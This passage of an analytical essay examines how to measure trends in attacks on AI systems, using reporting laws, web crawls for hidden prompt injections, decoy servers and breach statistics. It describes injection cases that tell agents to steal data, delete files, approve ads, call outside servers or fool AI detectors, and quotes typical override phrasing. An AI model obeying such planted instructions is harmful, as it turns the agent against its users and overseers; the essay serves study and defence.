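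These yearly figures would be hard to combine. A developer might have to report one incident to California, New York, Illinois and the EU, and a reader who added up the anonymised totals would count it four times. The states also count the incidents that officials have reviewed since the last report, so an incident from December could appear in the next year's figures, or later if the office is short of staff.

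Federal rules could also distort the count. California lets developers comply by following a federal reporting rule that the state has approved as equivalent, even if that rule doesn't require them to report anything to California. The state's total could then fall because a company had switched to federal reporting. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) avoids this by requiring such companies to send the state copies of their federal reports.

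A law can require reporting without keeping the reports secret. Since 2009, the US Department of Health and Human Services has had to publish a list of health-data breaches that affect 500 or more people. Each entry names the organisation and gives the number of people affected, the date of the report and the type of breach. Anyone can download the list and count the hacking cases. An AI law could require a similar list of agent hijackings above a certain size. The list could leave out the text of the attacks and perhaps be published after a delay.

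### Companies outside the law

The AI-specific state duties apply to a handful of developers, but many of the attacks happen at companies that use those developers' models. Cline, for example, did not train a frontier model, so it would have no duty under any of the three state laws. California limited its law this way to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

The Cyber Resilience Act applies much more broadly, covering manufacturers of all sizes and products already on sale. If the Cline attack had happened after September 2026, the unauthorised release would probably have counted as a severe incident, provided that the company was supplying its software commercially in the EU. A commercial supplier of a tool like Langflow would also have to report when it learned that attackers were exploiting a flaw in it. The Act's test for active exploitation is close to the KEV catalog's.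 But the Act leaves out many services that run entirely on a provider's own servers, and agents that companies build for themselves.

The breach forms that companies already have to fill in could include a question about whether the attacker gained access by manipulating an AI system and, if so, how. This would be much cheaper than a new reporting law for every small business with a chatbot. Such a law would also be unpopular, and many of those businesses would not notice an attack. Spain's data protection regulator has already recorded the alleged role of an AI agent in one breach, so this kind of detail can reach a regulator. The question would miss attacks that exposed no personal data, such as an agent tricked into making a payment or deleting a company's files. But it would cover the travel company's leak, and regulators could publish the totals without naming anyone.

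## The case for measuring attacks directly with crawls and decoy servers

A company can't report an attack it never noticed, even if the law requires it to report attacks. Supporters of direct measurement would therefore set up their own sensors instead of waiting for reports. They would run crawlers, which are programs that download web pages, so that researchers can search the pages for hidden instructions aimed at AI systems. They would also run decoy servers, or honeypots, such as VulnCheck's imitations of Langflow.

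The main advantage of direct measurement is that researchers can use the same method over time. A count of reports may double because more victims chose to report, but a decoy records every connection, including attacks that a victim might be too embarrassed to report. Suppose researchers run ten identical decoys for two years, and attackers try to break in 100 times a month at the start and 300 times a month at the end. The most likely explanation is that attackers have become more interested in that kind of server. Researchers can make a similar comparison for web pages by running the same search on archived copies of the web from different months.

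Decoys could also record attacks on a flaw before it appears on the CVE list. *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*, an August 2026 report by the cloud-security company Wiz on its own decoys, says that attackers often exploit a flaw in open-source AI software as soon as the fix appears in the public code, before the flaw has a CVE identifier.

### Google's search of the public web

In April 2026 Google published the results of a search for indirect prompt injections on the public web. It used Common Crawl, a public archive that releases monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion pages each. The search had three stages:

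1. A program picked out pages containing typical phrases, such as "if you are an AI" or an order to ignore earlier instructions.
2. Google's Gemini model judged the intent of the text and whether it belonged on the page or looked out of place.
3. People reviewed the results.

The program alone would have been nearly useless, because most pages with these phrases are research papers, blog posts and security articles about prompt injection. *Fooling AI Agents*, an article by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, even begins with a protective note telling AI agents not to follow the malicious examples further down.

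Many of the instructions Google found were harmless. Some site owners wanted AI assistants to change their tone as a joke, or to add context to a summary. Others wanted assistants to promote their business, or tried to keep AI agents away, in one case by luring them to a page that never finishes loading. A small number of pages contained instructions to steal data, and others contained commands to delete the files on a user's machine. Google considered these attempts crude and thought most came from individuals experimenting or playing pranks.

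Google repeated the search on several snapshots and found that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* called this "a sharp uptick". But Google gave no counts, so the rise could have been from 25 pages to 33, which could easily be chance, or from 25,000 to 33,000.

Google also didn't say whether it had adjusted for the size of the snapshots. If the February snapshot had 3 billion pages and the November one had 2 billion, a 32% rise in the number of malicious pages would mean that their share of all pages had fallen by about 12%. This would be easy to fix, since anyone can run the same search on every monthly snapshot and publish the number of malicious pages alongside the total.

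### Who writes the hidden instructions

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) did publish their counts in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot, some 1.2 billion web addresses, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. They added results from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for machines connected to the internet. This produced 31,206 candidates, which they grouped by similarity and checked by hand, confirming 15,387. Only 43% of the Common Crawl matches were real injections.

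The confirmed injections in Common Crawl were on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000, and these pages belonged to 285 hosts (roughly, separate websites). One host had 1,262 injections, each an instruction for AI systems to send the user to another site. A site owner could therefore quickly add or remove a thousand injections by changing a page template. Counting hosts instead of pages would avoid this, but it would understate attacks on a platform such as a job board, where hundreds of unrelated users can each post an injection.

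The wording was also repetitive, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of the injections. Researchers at the security company Forcepoint, whose findings Help Net Security covered, took templates shared between sites as a sign of organised tooling, which may be true of some of them. But much of the copying could just be people passing on a trick, since the most common template that Khodayari and colleagues found is only a request for random numbers, and another is a request for a story.

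Site operators themselves had placed about 80% of the injections in Common Crawl. Across all three sources, about 4,100 injections were meant to protect personal information or copyrighted text, and about 3,100 were meant to expose bots, for example with instructions for any AI filling in a form to include a certain word. Like Alibaba Cloud's prompts, these count as attacks despite their defensive purpose. Google seems to have left most of them out of its malicious category.

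Clearly malicious injections were much rarer. Only 13 tried to extract secrets or system prompts, and 157, from 24 hosts, contained destructive commands, such as deleting a database. If Google's malicious category was about this size, one site owner could have produced the whole 32% rise by adding a hidden command to about 50 pages.

### Why looking back cannot show growth

Khodayari and colleagues also looked up older copies of their Common Crawl pages in the Internet Archive to see how long the injections had been there.

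| Time before October 2025 | Pages with an archived copy | Share already carrying an injection |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 9,236 | 93.1% |
| 6 months | 8,896 | 77.3% |
| 12 months | 8,620 | 65.8% |

The table includes only pages that had an injection in October 2025. A page that had one in 2024 but dropped it in the summer of 2025 is missing. Because the table can show when injections were added but not when they were removed, reading it from the bottom up doesn't establish that they became more common over the year.

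Suppose that 9,000 pages carry an injection at any time, and that every year site owners remove 3,000 injections and others add 3,000. The total would not grow, but on any date 6,000 of the 9,000 pages, or 67%, would have had an injection a year earlier, which is almost the published figure. The share would also be 67% if the total had fallen by 40% over the year, from 15,000 pages to 9,000, because 9,000 pages had dropped their injections and 3,000 new ones had appeared.

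In January 2026, the researchers reopened the pages that had an injection in their HTML elements and found that site owners had removed 34% of these injections, for instance because a job advert had closed. To measure growth in the number of injections, the researchers would have to run the same search on the whole October 2024 snapshot and compare the totals.

The table still shows that many injections last a long time, so the total from a monthly crawl will mostly reflect injections written long ago. Someone who wants to know what attackers are doing now should count the injections that are new since the previous crawl.

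### What decoy servers record

A decoy server has no legitimate users, so nearly every connection to it comes from someone scanning or attacking. Researchers might set up a server that responds like Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own machine, and leave it open to the internet. They would then log each visitor's address, the time and the request.

GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, recorded 91,403 "attack sessions" on its decoy Ollama servers between October 2025 and January 2026. Security Boulevard's *Attackers Probing Popular LLMs Looking for Access to APIs* (2026) presented the total as the latest example of hackers targeting AI infrastructure. GreyNoise described two campaigns behind the total.

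In the larger campaign, visitors from two internet addresses sent the decoys requests for more than 70 AI models over eleven days from 28 December. Most of the prompts were innocuous. The visitors sent "hi" 32,716 times and repeatedly asked how many states the United States has. GreyNoise thinks they were professional attackers looking for badly configured servers that would give them free access to paid AI models. Both addresses had previously been used to exploit software flaws.

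In the other campaign, 62 addresses in 27 countries tried to make the decoys contact an outside server, which would prove that the trick had worked. GreyNoise thinks they were probably security researchers or bug bounty hunters because they used a standard research technique, although the scale and the Christmas timing suggested that some were pushing the limits of acceptable research.

The two campaigns look very different depending on the unit:

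| Unit | Probing for AI models | Making servers call out |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 80,469 (88% of all sessions) | At most 10,934 (12%) |
| Addresses | 2 (3% of the addresses in both) | 62 (97%) |
| Campaigns | 1 | 1 |
| GreyNoise's judgement | Professional attackers | Probably researchers |

Most of the sessions came from one big criminal operation, but most of the addresses belonged to researchers. A chart of daily sessions would have shown a roughly fiftyfold jump at the end of December, caused entirely by two addresses, and a collapse once they stopped. Counting campaigns is less sensitive to such bursts, but somebody has to decide which sessions belong together. GreyNoise did this partly by noticing that 99% of the attempts to make servers open outbound connections had the same technical fingerprint.

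It is also debatable whether asking a server how many states there are is an attack. CISA wouldn't accept it as evidence of exploitation for the KEV catalog, since scanning doesn't qualify. But someone looking for a server to use without permission is doing more than counting servers.

### What attackers do after they get in

Decoys can also show what intruders want from such a server, which the CVE record for Langflow did not. Wiz ran decoys imitating Langflow and several other AI tools for 90 days. One intruder on the Langflow decoy apparently wanted only its computing power. The intruder installed a program that mines cryptocurrency and hid it in a folder with the same name as one that Anthropic's Claude Code creates.

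Attackers often wanted more from LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests to many AI providers and can hold a key for each. Some extracted the gateway's master key from the memory of the running program, so they or whoever wrote their tool must have known LiteLLM well. Others installed miners there too, through a flaw that CISA added to the KEV catalog in June 2026.

Wiz also reported what it calls blind prompt injection. Attackers sent prompts meant to make an agent run a command that would contact an outside server, which would show them that the agent had obeyed even if they could not see its answer. Wiz saw the resulting commands but not the prompts, and the example it published is a plausible reconstruction. An incident database should label it as a reconstruction.

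Wiz published no totals or rates for any of this. The report is good evidence that people attack AI tools and have learned how these tools work, but without these figures, another report a year later could not show whether the number of attacks had risen.

### Measurements since the spring

Several companies have run similar decoys, though none repeated GreyNoise's measurement exactly. Cohen and Fogel (2026), of the security company Pillar Security, recorded 35,000 sessions in 40 days in December 2025 and January 2026, and described a criminal marketplace for access to other people's AI servers. Their decoys received about 875 sessions a day, while the two addresses in GreyNoise's data sent more than 7,000 a day in an overlapping period. The difference shows how much session counts depend on whose decoys a busy attacker happens to find.

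Zenity Labs, the research arm of a company that secures AI agents, ran decoys from 22 February to 3 June 2026. They received about 60,000 requests checking whether a server was working or which version it ran, from 235 addresses. One address sent about 23,000 requests, and another sent "Hi" to each of eight models 2,619 times, or nearly 21,000 times in all. Together, these two addresses presumably account for about 70% of the total. The two companies imitated different software and counted different things, so comparing the winter count of 91,403 with the spring count of 60,000 can't show whether attacks fell.

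The companies also interpret similar behaviour differently. Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Using Ollama's Model Downloader as a Server-Side Weapon* describes the same trick that GreyNoise had attributed to probable researchers, but calls the visitors "threat actors". Its sightings span three weeks in the spring, which confirms that people were still using the trick. However, a chart of "malicious sessions" could rise or fall depending on which company's analysts labelled the sessions.

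Experienced attackers may also recognise a decoy and leave it alone. Censys' *Ollama Drama* found that over half of the hosts with an open Ollama server were in one Amazon network. Censys suspected that many of these were decoys because they offered an implausible number of unrelated services, and it had already labelled one a honeypot. Attackers could spot decoys in the same way, and the decoys would then record mainly careless attackers.

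Decoys can distort counts of real servers. In February 2026 Wiz scanned 3,074 publicly reachable LiteLLM gateways and found that 294, or 9.6%, accepted the default master key, according to Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise*. Scans like this could provide the number of exposed servers needed to turn a count of attacks into a rate. But some of the 294 may have been decoys, because researchers leave the default key in place to attract intruders.

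### What one AI provider has published

An AI provider can see attacks that outsiders can't, because its own systems read the pages. The closest thing to a published series comes from Perplexity, whose browser agent visits websites for users. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used pages the agent read between 1 September 2025 and 21 September 2026.

They started with about 603,000 pages flagged by an AI detector and added a sample of up to 3,000 pages a day that contained suspicious phrases. After removing duplicates, they had three leading AI models judge each page twice. They kept a page if at least four of the six votes found an instruction trying to divert the agent from its task. Only 58,036 pages passed, about 5% of the candidates. After further checks, the researchers counted the distinct injections by the date on which each first appeared:

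| Period | New distinct injections | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 1,573 | 52 |
| October to December 2025 | 13,500 | 147 |
| January to March 2026 | 4,281 | 48 |
| April to June 2026 | 7,437 | 82 |
| 1 July to 21 September 2026 | 3,761 | 45 |

Perplexity's count fell by 68% from the last quarter of 2025 to the first quarter of 2026, around the time Google's malicious category grew by 32%. These results don't strictly contradict each other, because Google counted malicious text on public pages, while Perplexity counted every new injection its agent encountered, including harmless ones. But anyone who cites one of them as the trend should explain why they discount the other.

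The fall isn't good evidence that attacks declined, either. Chen and colleagues don't say how many pages the agent read in each quarter, and the agent would find more injections if people used it more or sent it to different sites. They also count each injection only once, on its earliest date, and leave out later copies. Khodayari and colleagues found that many injections on the web are old, so a newly installed sensor would first detect those that had already accumulated. Perplexity could fix much of this by publishing how many pages the agent read and how many times it encountered any injection, old or new.

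Other companies' reports are less helpful for this purpose. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) leads with findings about intruders who use AI to break into systems, which belong in a separate count from attacks on AI systems.

### From attempts to harm

A crawl can find an instruction on a page but can't show whether any AI system followed it. Unit 42 found a page advertising "military glasses" with 24 hidden attempts to persuade an AI reviewer to approve the advert. Unit 42 called this the first reported real-world case of its kind, but said it knew of no confirmed success against an ad reviewer in use. An incident database that only includes cases of harm would omit it.

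Researchers can partly fill this gap by trying the injections themselves. Khodayari and colleagues gave 100 of the injections they had found to 13 AI models, asking each model to summarise the page. They presented each page in four forms, making 5,200 runs. The models rarely obeyed. Smaller models followed 8% of the injections when they received the page as plain text, which removes signs that the instruction was hidden. Across all the models, the rate was 3.9% for plain text and 0.2% for the raw response from the server. (The raw figure is flattering, because about a quarter of those runs failed, mostly because the page was too long for the model.)

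Chen and colleagues got a similar result with agents that could use tools. The original injections succeeded on 0.49% to 4% of tasks, depending on the model. But when an automated attacker could revise each injection up to 63 times in response to the agent's behaviour, the success rate rose to 31% for the most resistant model and 95% for the least.

The number of attempts is an unreliable proxy for harm because the success rate can change. If agents meet 10,000 injections a month and obey 2%, 200 attacks succeed. If attackers adapt their wording and the success rate rises to 50%, 5,000 succeed, although the number of injections hasn't changed. Counts of attempts over time should therefore come with regular tests of how often current AI systems obey a fresh sample of injections, using the same tasks each time.

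### Channels and wording that sensors miss

Common Crawl skips sites that require a login or disallow crawlers, which includes most social media. It also can't read email, the route used in EchoLeak. In Perplexity's data, about a quarter of the injections that came from real websites were in shared documents, email or social media, which a crawl would mostly miss (*BrowseSafe++*). The true share could be higher or lower, because this figure depends on what Perplexity's users ask the agent to read.

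Searching for known phrases is another weakness. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of their injections try to replace the AI's task directly, typically by telling it to ignore previous instructions, but they found these injections by searching for such phrases. Chen and colleagues, who relied mainly on an AI detector, classed only 11% of their injections as the "ignore previous" type. Attempts to give the agent a new role or lead it through several steps were more common. The categories aren't quite comparable, but a phrase search probably misses a lot, and it will miss more if attackers stop using the known phrases.

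Language seems to matter less. About 89% of the injections in *BrowseSafe++* were at least partly in English, even though many were on pages in other languages.

AI detectors can recognise new wording, but they also make mistakes. GPT-6 Astra, the best general-purpose model that Chen and colleagues tested, wrongly flagged about 14% of clean pages. At that rate, a billion clean pages would produce about 140 million false alarms, which is why Google and Khodayari's team searched for phrases first. Attackers can also target the detector. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the company found scripts with hidden instructions meant to manipulate its AI detection. If such an instruction caused Gemini to classify a malicious page as harmless, Google could leave the page out of its count before any person saw it.

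Crawls can deal with new wording because archived pages don't change. When researchers learn a new phrase, they can add it to the search and rerun the whole series, so the old and new months stay comparable. Victim reports can't be updated this way, because nobody can go back and ask the victims of 2024 a question that the reporting form left out. Rerunning a search doesn't help with email or private documents, which only the provider can measure, or with decoys, which can't record attacks on software they didn't imitate at the time.

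### Sensors owned by companies that sell protection

Most of these measurements come from security vendors, which have good data and skilled analysts but also benefit if readers are alarmed. Wiz and Unit 42 link their findings to their own security products, and GreyNoise sells intelligence about attackers. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* says that the company runs decoys to improve its own detection products, and that decoy coverage of AI systems is still limited.

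The effect is easier to see in their wording than in their numbers. Unit 42 concluded that attackers were "actively" weaponising indirect prompt injection, while Google found similar instructions on the web and mostly saw pranks and experiments. Unit 42 grades severity by the attacker's apparent intent, so it rates a hidden line telling an AI to delete its database as "critical", whether or not any AI would do it. Google thought its own examples of destructive commands were unlikely to work. Google isn't neutral either, since it sells AI systems that people might hesitate to use if they thought the web was full of attacks.

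Unit 42 also published percentages without totals. It found that 9.5% of the intentions it identified were attempts to get past AI content moderation. That could mean 2 cases out of 21 or 950 out of 10,000. Readers can't check such a figure or compare it with next year's.

This objection applies more to the present owners than to the method. A university or public body could run its own decoys, keep them unchanged and publish every session with the visitors' addresses grouped into campaigns. Crawls are even easier, because the archive is public and anyone can check the result. Khodayari and colleagues collected their data in about four weeks using 50 programs in parallel, so a modest research group could probably repeat the search several times a year.

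## When a rising count shows rising attacks

Counts of reports can rise when attackers have done nothing new, so people who want to measure attacks directly don't trust them. Supporters of databases and reporting laws mostly accept that counts have this problem but think careful record-keeping can deal with it. Listing everything that has to happen before an attack appears in a record helps to judge who is right.

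### What goes into a count

There has to be a system to attack, and somebody has to attack it and succeed. The victim has to notice, somebody has to disclose the attack, and the database's editors have to find the case and accept it. The expected number of recorded incidents in a year is the product of these steps:

recorded incidents = systems exposed × attacks per system × share that succeed × share detected × share disclosed × share collected

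Each share applies only to the attacks left after the previous step, so the share disclosed is a share of detected attacks. A record of attempts would leave out the success rate.

Suppose companies run 10,000 AI agents, each agent faces one attack a year on average, and 1% of attacks succeed, which makes 10 successes per 1,000 agents. Victims notice 20% of the successful attacks and disclose 10% of those they notice, and the database collects every disclosed case. A year later there are twice as many agents, and companies have become better at noticing attacks and more willing to talk about them:

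| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems exposed | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Attacks per system | 1 | 1 |
| Share that succeed | 1% | 1% |
| Share detected | 20% | 30% |
| Share disclosed | 10% | 20% |
| Share collected | 100% | 100% |
| Recorded incidents | 2 | 12 |

The count is six times as high, but an agent is no more likely to suffer a successful attack than before. Someone who saw only the 2 and the 12 could not distinguish this from a year in which attackers succeeded six times as often against the same 10,000 agents. A real rise can also go unseen. If successful attacks doubled while victims disclosed half as large a share of the attacks they noticed, the count would not change.

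Multiplying the last three shares gives the reporting rate, the share of real incidents that end up in the record. In the example, it rises from 2% to 6%. *On the evolution of data breach reporting patterns and frequency* (Avanzi, Tan and colleagues, 2023) calls this rate the "reporting propensity" and points out that a trend can be measured without knowing it, as long as it stays the same. If recorded incidents rise from 20 to 40, real incidents doubled, whether the rate is a steady 2% or a steady 6%.

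A legal duty to report could keep the share of attacks that victims disclose fairly steady, but it can't do much about the share they notice. Decoy servers avoid both problems, but they can't show how often attackers succeed against real systems and their defences.

The number of recorded incidents can also rise because the mix of attacks changes, even if the total number of attacks stays the same. Suppose 10% of data leaks are recorded but only 1% of hijackings of coding agents are. A year with 500 of each would produce 55 recorded incidents. If the next year had 800 leaks and 200 hijackings, the total would still be 1,000, but recorded incidents would rise 49% to 82. A dashboard should therefore show the trend for each kind of attack separately.

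### More attacks, more attacks per system, or more harm

"Attacks are rising" could mean more attacks in total, more attacks per system, or more harm. In the example, successful attacks doubled from 100 to 200 because the number of agents doubled while the rate per agent stayed the same. A company deciding whether to install an agent would care mainly about the rate, but incident investigators would have twice as much work.

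Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025) reports these measures separately for all kinds of cyber incidents. Publicly known incidents rose from about 450 a quarter in 2008 to about 3,000 in 2024. (The study calls this a 650% increase, but the rounded figures give about 570%.) Over the same period, a typical firm's modelled chance of having at least one incident in the next year nearly quadrupled, from 2.5% to 9.3%. The median loss per incident grew much faster, from $190,000 to almost $3 million.

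The trend also depends on firm size. Firms with less than $100 million in annual revenue suffered the largest share of incidents. But when Cyentia Institute divided incidents by the number of firms of each size, corporations with more than $100 billion in revenue had by far the highest rate. The yearly risk to these corporations has been falling, by half according to the study's summary and by a third according to its main text, while the risk to small firms has more than doubled.

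All these figures are for incidents that became public, and the loss figures probably come from far fewer cases. *Time dynamics of cyber risk* (Eling, Ibragimov and Ning, 2023) drew 111,253 incidents from an earlier version of the same commercial database. The financial loss was known for only 5,789 of them, about 5%. If companies have become more likely to disclose big losses than small ones, the median loss would rise even if the typical attack did no more damage than before.

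### Bias in counts of vulnerabilities

People who maintain software vulnerability databases have complained about careless use of their numbers for years. Christey and Martin (2013), in *Buying Into the Bias*, wrote that they were "sick of" sloppy research based on such data. Christey had co-written the 1999 proposal for the CVE list, and Martin worked on a separate database. They described four kinds of bias:

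- Selection bias: researchers choose which products to examine and which flaws to look for, and database editors can't follow every source.
- Publication bias: researchers and editors publish only some of what they find.
- Abstraction bias: one database gives ten flaws a single identifier, while another gives them ten.
- Measurement bias: people make mistakes when they analyse or score a flaw. A vague report often gets the score for the worst possible impact, for example.

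One or two people can change a trend. In August 2008, a single researcher with a simple search method caused a spike in reports of symlink flaws, which let an attacker use a link to redirect a program to the wrong file. Starting in 2012, two researchers greatly raised the count for one product, which might have made it look unusually insecure compared with its rivals.

A count can also fall for reasons unrelated to security. One prominent researcher published many flaws in industrial control systems, then started a business and kept new findings private as a competitive advantage. Christey and Martin expected journalists to compare the totals for 2012 and 2013 without mentioning this.

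AI databases are at least as prone to these problems, because automated tools can now do work that once took a determined researcher months. For example, one test program produced 88 reports for AVID about a single model in a day. Records of attacks also have close equivalents of selection and publication bias, which affect the shares of attacks that are detected and disclosed.

### The argument over data breaches

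Researchers have disagreed for more than ten years about whether data breaches in the United States are increasing, even though they have had far more cases to work with than anyone studying attacks on AI.

*Hype and heavy tails* (Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest, 2016) used a public list of data breaches kept by the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a non-profit organisation. The list contained 4,571 breaches made public between 2005 and September 2015, and 2,253 of them had an estimate of how many records leaked. The researchers separated malicious breaches, such as hacking, from negligent ones, such as losing a laptop.

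Breach sizes varied enormously. A log-normal distribution fitted the malicious breaches well, meaning that the logarithm of the number of records follows a bell curve. The median was 3,141 records, but the fitted curve implies that about one breach in six exceeds 80,000 and about one in 44 exceeds 2 million. With such a heavy-tailed distribution, one breach can expose more records than all the others that year combined, so yearly totals vary widely even when the underlying risk stays the same.

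Edwards and colleagues then fitted models in which the typical size and daily number of breaches stayed constant or followed a straight line or a curve over time, with a penalty for each added complication. The constant model scored best for both size and number, and for both malicious and negligent breaches. The security company Symantec had reported a 493% rise in leaked records from 2012 to 2013, which falls to 282% after a correction to the size of one breach. In the researchers' simulations with no trend, the total number of leaked records still rose by 282% or more in 17.6% of year-to-year comparisons.

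They also say that a 62% rise in the *number* of breaches would occur by chance in 14% of comparisons, which seems too high. Their daily averages imply about 206 breaches a year with a standard deviation of about 16, so if the days are independent, a 62% jump should almost never happen. Large swings in the number of breaches therefore deserve more attention than the paper suggests, though swings in leaked records remain weak evidence of a trend.

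One study from around the same time and several later ones contradict the finding of no trend. Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette (2015), in *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy*, found that very large breaches had become relatively more common between 2007 and 2015. Under their 2015 model, a breach of more than 50,000 records has a 10% chance of exceeding 10 million, compared with about 4% if the 2007 value for the tail is used with the same maximum size. Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette (2019), in *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond*, found from 1,713 breaches of more than 10,000 records that hacking breaches were getting both larger and more frequent. Eling and colleagues found in three databases that malicious incidents had grown exponentially for two decades.

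Part of the disagreement may come from the categories. The 781 malicious breaches in *Hype and heavy tails* consisted of 469 cases of hacking, 282 of misuse by insiders and 30 of payment card fraud. If hacking rose while insider cases fell, the total could stay flat. The Cyentia Institute finds that insider misuse has become a smaller share of incidents.

The databases may also have changed. Avanzi and colleagues argue that such databases can grow because states pass disclosure laws, journalists write more about breaches, and the people running the databases add sources. They therefore used breach notices that eight state attorneys general received directly under state law, and left out the years before notification became mandatory. They found that the number of breaches was fairly stable until 2020 and then rose in all eight states.

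This is the most convincing of these studies on frequency, because the reporting rules stayed much the same. It supports Edwards and colleagues for the few years the two studies share, and gives good reason to think breaches increased later. But one breach can be counted many times. If hackers break into a supplier, every affected client has to send its own notice, and a company with customers in several states may notify all of those states. The researchers did not know how far such cases explained the similar trends across states. An attack on one AI provider with thousands of business customers would raise the same problem.

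A flat total can also be a sign of improvement. Companies stored more and more personal data between 2005 and 2015, so a steady number of breaches over that period would mean fewer breaches relative to the amount of data stored.

### Surveys that depend on one or two answers

Surveys avoid some of these problems because they can reach victims who never reported anything. But they are bad at measuring losses, as *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (Florêncio and Herley, 2016) explains. Suppose researchers survey 1,000 people, and one claims to have lost $50,000 while the rest report no losses. The average is $50 per person. If the researchers apply that average to 200 million adults, they will estimate $10 billion in losses from one unverified answer.

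In a 2006 US government survey of identity theft, the researchers discarded two of about 5,000 answers, one because it didn't describe identity theft and the other because it didn't match the record. Keeping them would have added $37.3 billion to the estimate, roughly tripling it.

Such errors don't cancel out, because respondents can overstate a loss by any amount but can't report one below zero. People who have suffered an attack may also be more willing to answer. If 1% of a population are victims, and half of them respond but only a tenth of everyone else does, nearly 5% of respondents will be victims. When the crime is rare, even a few mistaken or dishonest answers can outnumber those from real victims.

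A survey of companies about attacks on their AI systems would have all these problems, and many companies would also be unsure what counts as an attack. Whoever runs it should at least publish the median loss, the number of respondents who reported any loss, and the share of the total that came from the largest reported loss. Florêncio and Herley found that most cybercrime surveys published only an average or a total.

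### Fixed panels

When the set of reporting companies changes, the simplest way to measure the trend is to compare the same companies each year. Suppose 40 companies report 60 hijacked agents in one year, and 60 companies, including the original 40, report 90 the next. The total has risen by half, but if the original 40 report 60 again, the whole increase comes from the new companies. A dashboard could publish both the total and the count from the original 40, and use only the second for the trend.

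This assumes that each member notices and reports the same share of its incidents every year. A member that buys a better monitoring tool breaks the assumption, so members should say when they change their tools. The panel will also look safer if a company leaves after a disastrous attack. The result applies only to the panel, whose members may be more careful than most.

### A stated exposure figure

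A panel's members may install more agents, so their incident count also needs a denominator. The choice of denominator can determine whether the rate rises or falls. Suppose incidents rise from 12 to 18 while the number of tasks agents perform rises from 1 million to 3 million and the number of companies using agents rises from 100 to 120. Incidents per million tasks fall from 12 to 6, but incidents per 100 companies rise from 12 to 15.

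Dividing by exposure assumes that, other things being equal, twice the exposure brings twice the attacks. This is plausible for an agent that reads web pages, since each page might contain a hidden instruction, but less plausible when attackers pick their targets by hand. A bank doesn't become twice as attractive to attackers when it runs its chatbot on a second server. The dashboard's builders should choose the denominator before they see the results and publish it with the count.

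### Correction for late reports

The latest months in a database nearly always show too few attacks, because many have not been added yet. Wheatley and colleagues measured how long breaches took to enter one database in the second half of 2012. Half arrived within 49 days, but the average was 190 days because a tenth took more than 570.

Insurers have long corrected for this with a table that sorts events by when they happened and how long the report took. An example for attacks on AI agents might look like this, assuming that no reports arrive after the third quarter:

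| Attack happened in | Reported in the same quarter | One quarter later | Two quarters later | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | 20 | 20 | 10 | 50 |
| April to June | 24 | 24 | not yet known | 48 |
| July to September | 30 | not yet known | not yet known | 30 |

Attacks were probably increasing, even though a chart of the totals would fall from 50 to 48 to 30. For attacks between January and March, only 40% of the reports arrived in the same quarter, and 80% had arrived by the end of the next quarter. Dividing the later totals by these shares gives 48 / 0.8 = 60 for April to June and 30 / 0.4 = 75 for July to September.

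Avanzi and colleagues saw the same reversal in real data. The raw count of breaches seemed to fall after 2020, but the trend was upward once they added an estimate of the reports still to come.

The correction is reliable only if new reports arrive as fast as old ones or the model accounts for the change. In the eight states, the share of breaches reported in the quarter they happened fell from more than 30% in 2017 to less than 15% in 2021. With 15 early reports, a 30% share would give an estimated final total of 50, and a 15% share would give 100. A new 72-hour reporting deadline would cause the opposite error, because reports would arrive sooner and the old shares would inflate the estimate.

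All of this requires a record of both the date of the attack and the date of the report. Only eight of the 17 states that published breach notices in 2023 clearly gave both dates.

### Marked breaks

When a law, a definition or a search method changes, the chart should show a break, and nobody should calculate a trend across it. Australia's breach notifications jumped eightfold under its compulsory scheme, which is a good reason for this rule. The break can also come later than the law. North Dakota required breach notices from April 2015, but its published records begin in January 2019, so Avanzi and colleagues left out the years between.

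When the counting method changes, builders can sometimes make the old and new counts comparable by running both methods together for a while. If the old search finds 40 hidden instructions in March and the new one finds 60, they could multiply earlier results by 1.5. This assumes that the new search would also have found 50% more in every earlier month. It probably wouldn't have if attackers had only recently started using the wording it picks up. If researchers have archived the earlier pages, rerunning the new search on them is better than adjusting the old counts.

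### Intervals for small counts

Small counts vary a lot by chance. If incidents happen independently and at a steady average rate, their counts follow a Poisson distribution. The 95% confidence interval for the true average is then 1.6 to 11.7 for a count of 5, and 4.1 to 17.1 for a count of 9. A rise from 5 to 9 is an 80% increase, but two years with the same true average would split 14 incidents at least this unevenly about 42% of the time.

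By contrast, a statistician would call the rise from 2 to 12 in the first example significant, because chance would produce such an uneven split only about 1.3% of the time. Yet the rate of successful attacks per agent had not changed. An interval accounts for chance but not for better detection or fuller disclosure.

The Poisson assumption is also often wrong. Edwards and colleagues found that it fitted the daily number of breaches very badly, because breaches clustered more than independent events would. Attacks on AI are also likely to cluster, since one attacker may use the same trick on many targets. If 12 incidents came from three campaigns of four each, only three events were independent, and the interval is 0.6 to 8.8 campaigns, or about 2 to 35 incidents. If all 12 had been independent, it would be 6 to 21 incidents. A dashboard should therefore record which incidents seem to come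 from the same campaign.

### Estimating the unseen from two lists

To estimate how many fish live in a lake, ecologists catch some, tag and release them, and later catch more. If few fish in the second catch have tags, the lake probably contains many that nobody caught. The simplest version of the method multiplies the sizes of the two catches and divides by the number of tagged fish in the second. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) describes this method, called capture-recapture, and mentions that researchers have also used it to estimate the number of faults in a large program.

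The same could work for two incident databases. Suppose one lists 120 attacks on AI systems in a year, another lists 80, and 20 attacks appear in both:

estimated total = 120 × 80 / 20 = 480

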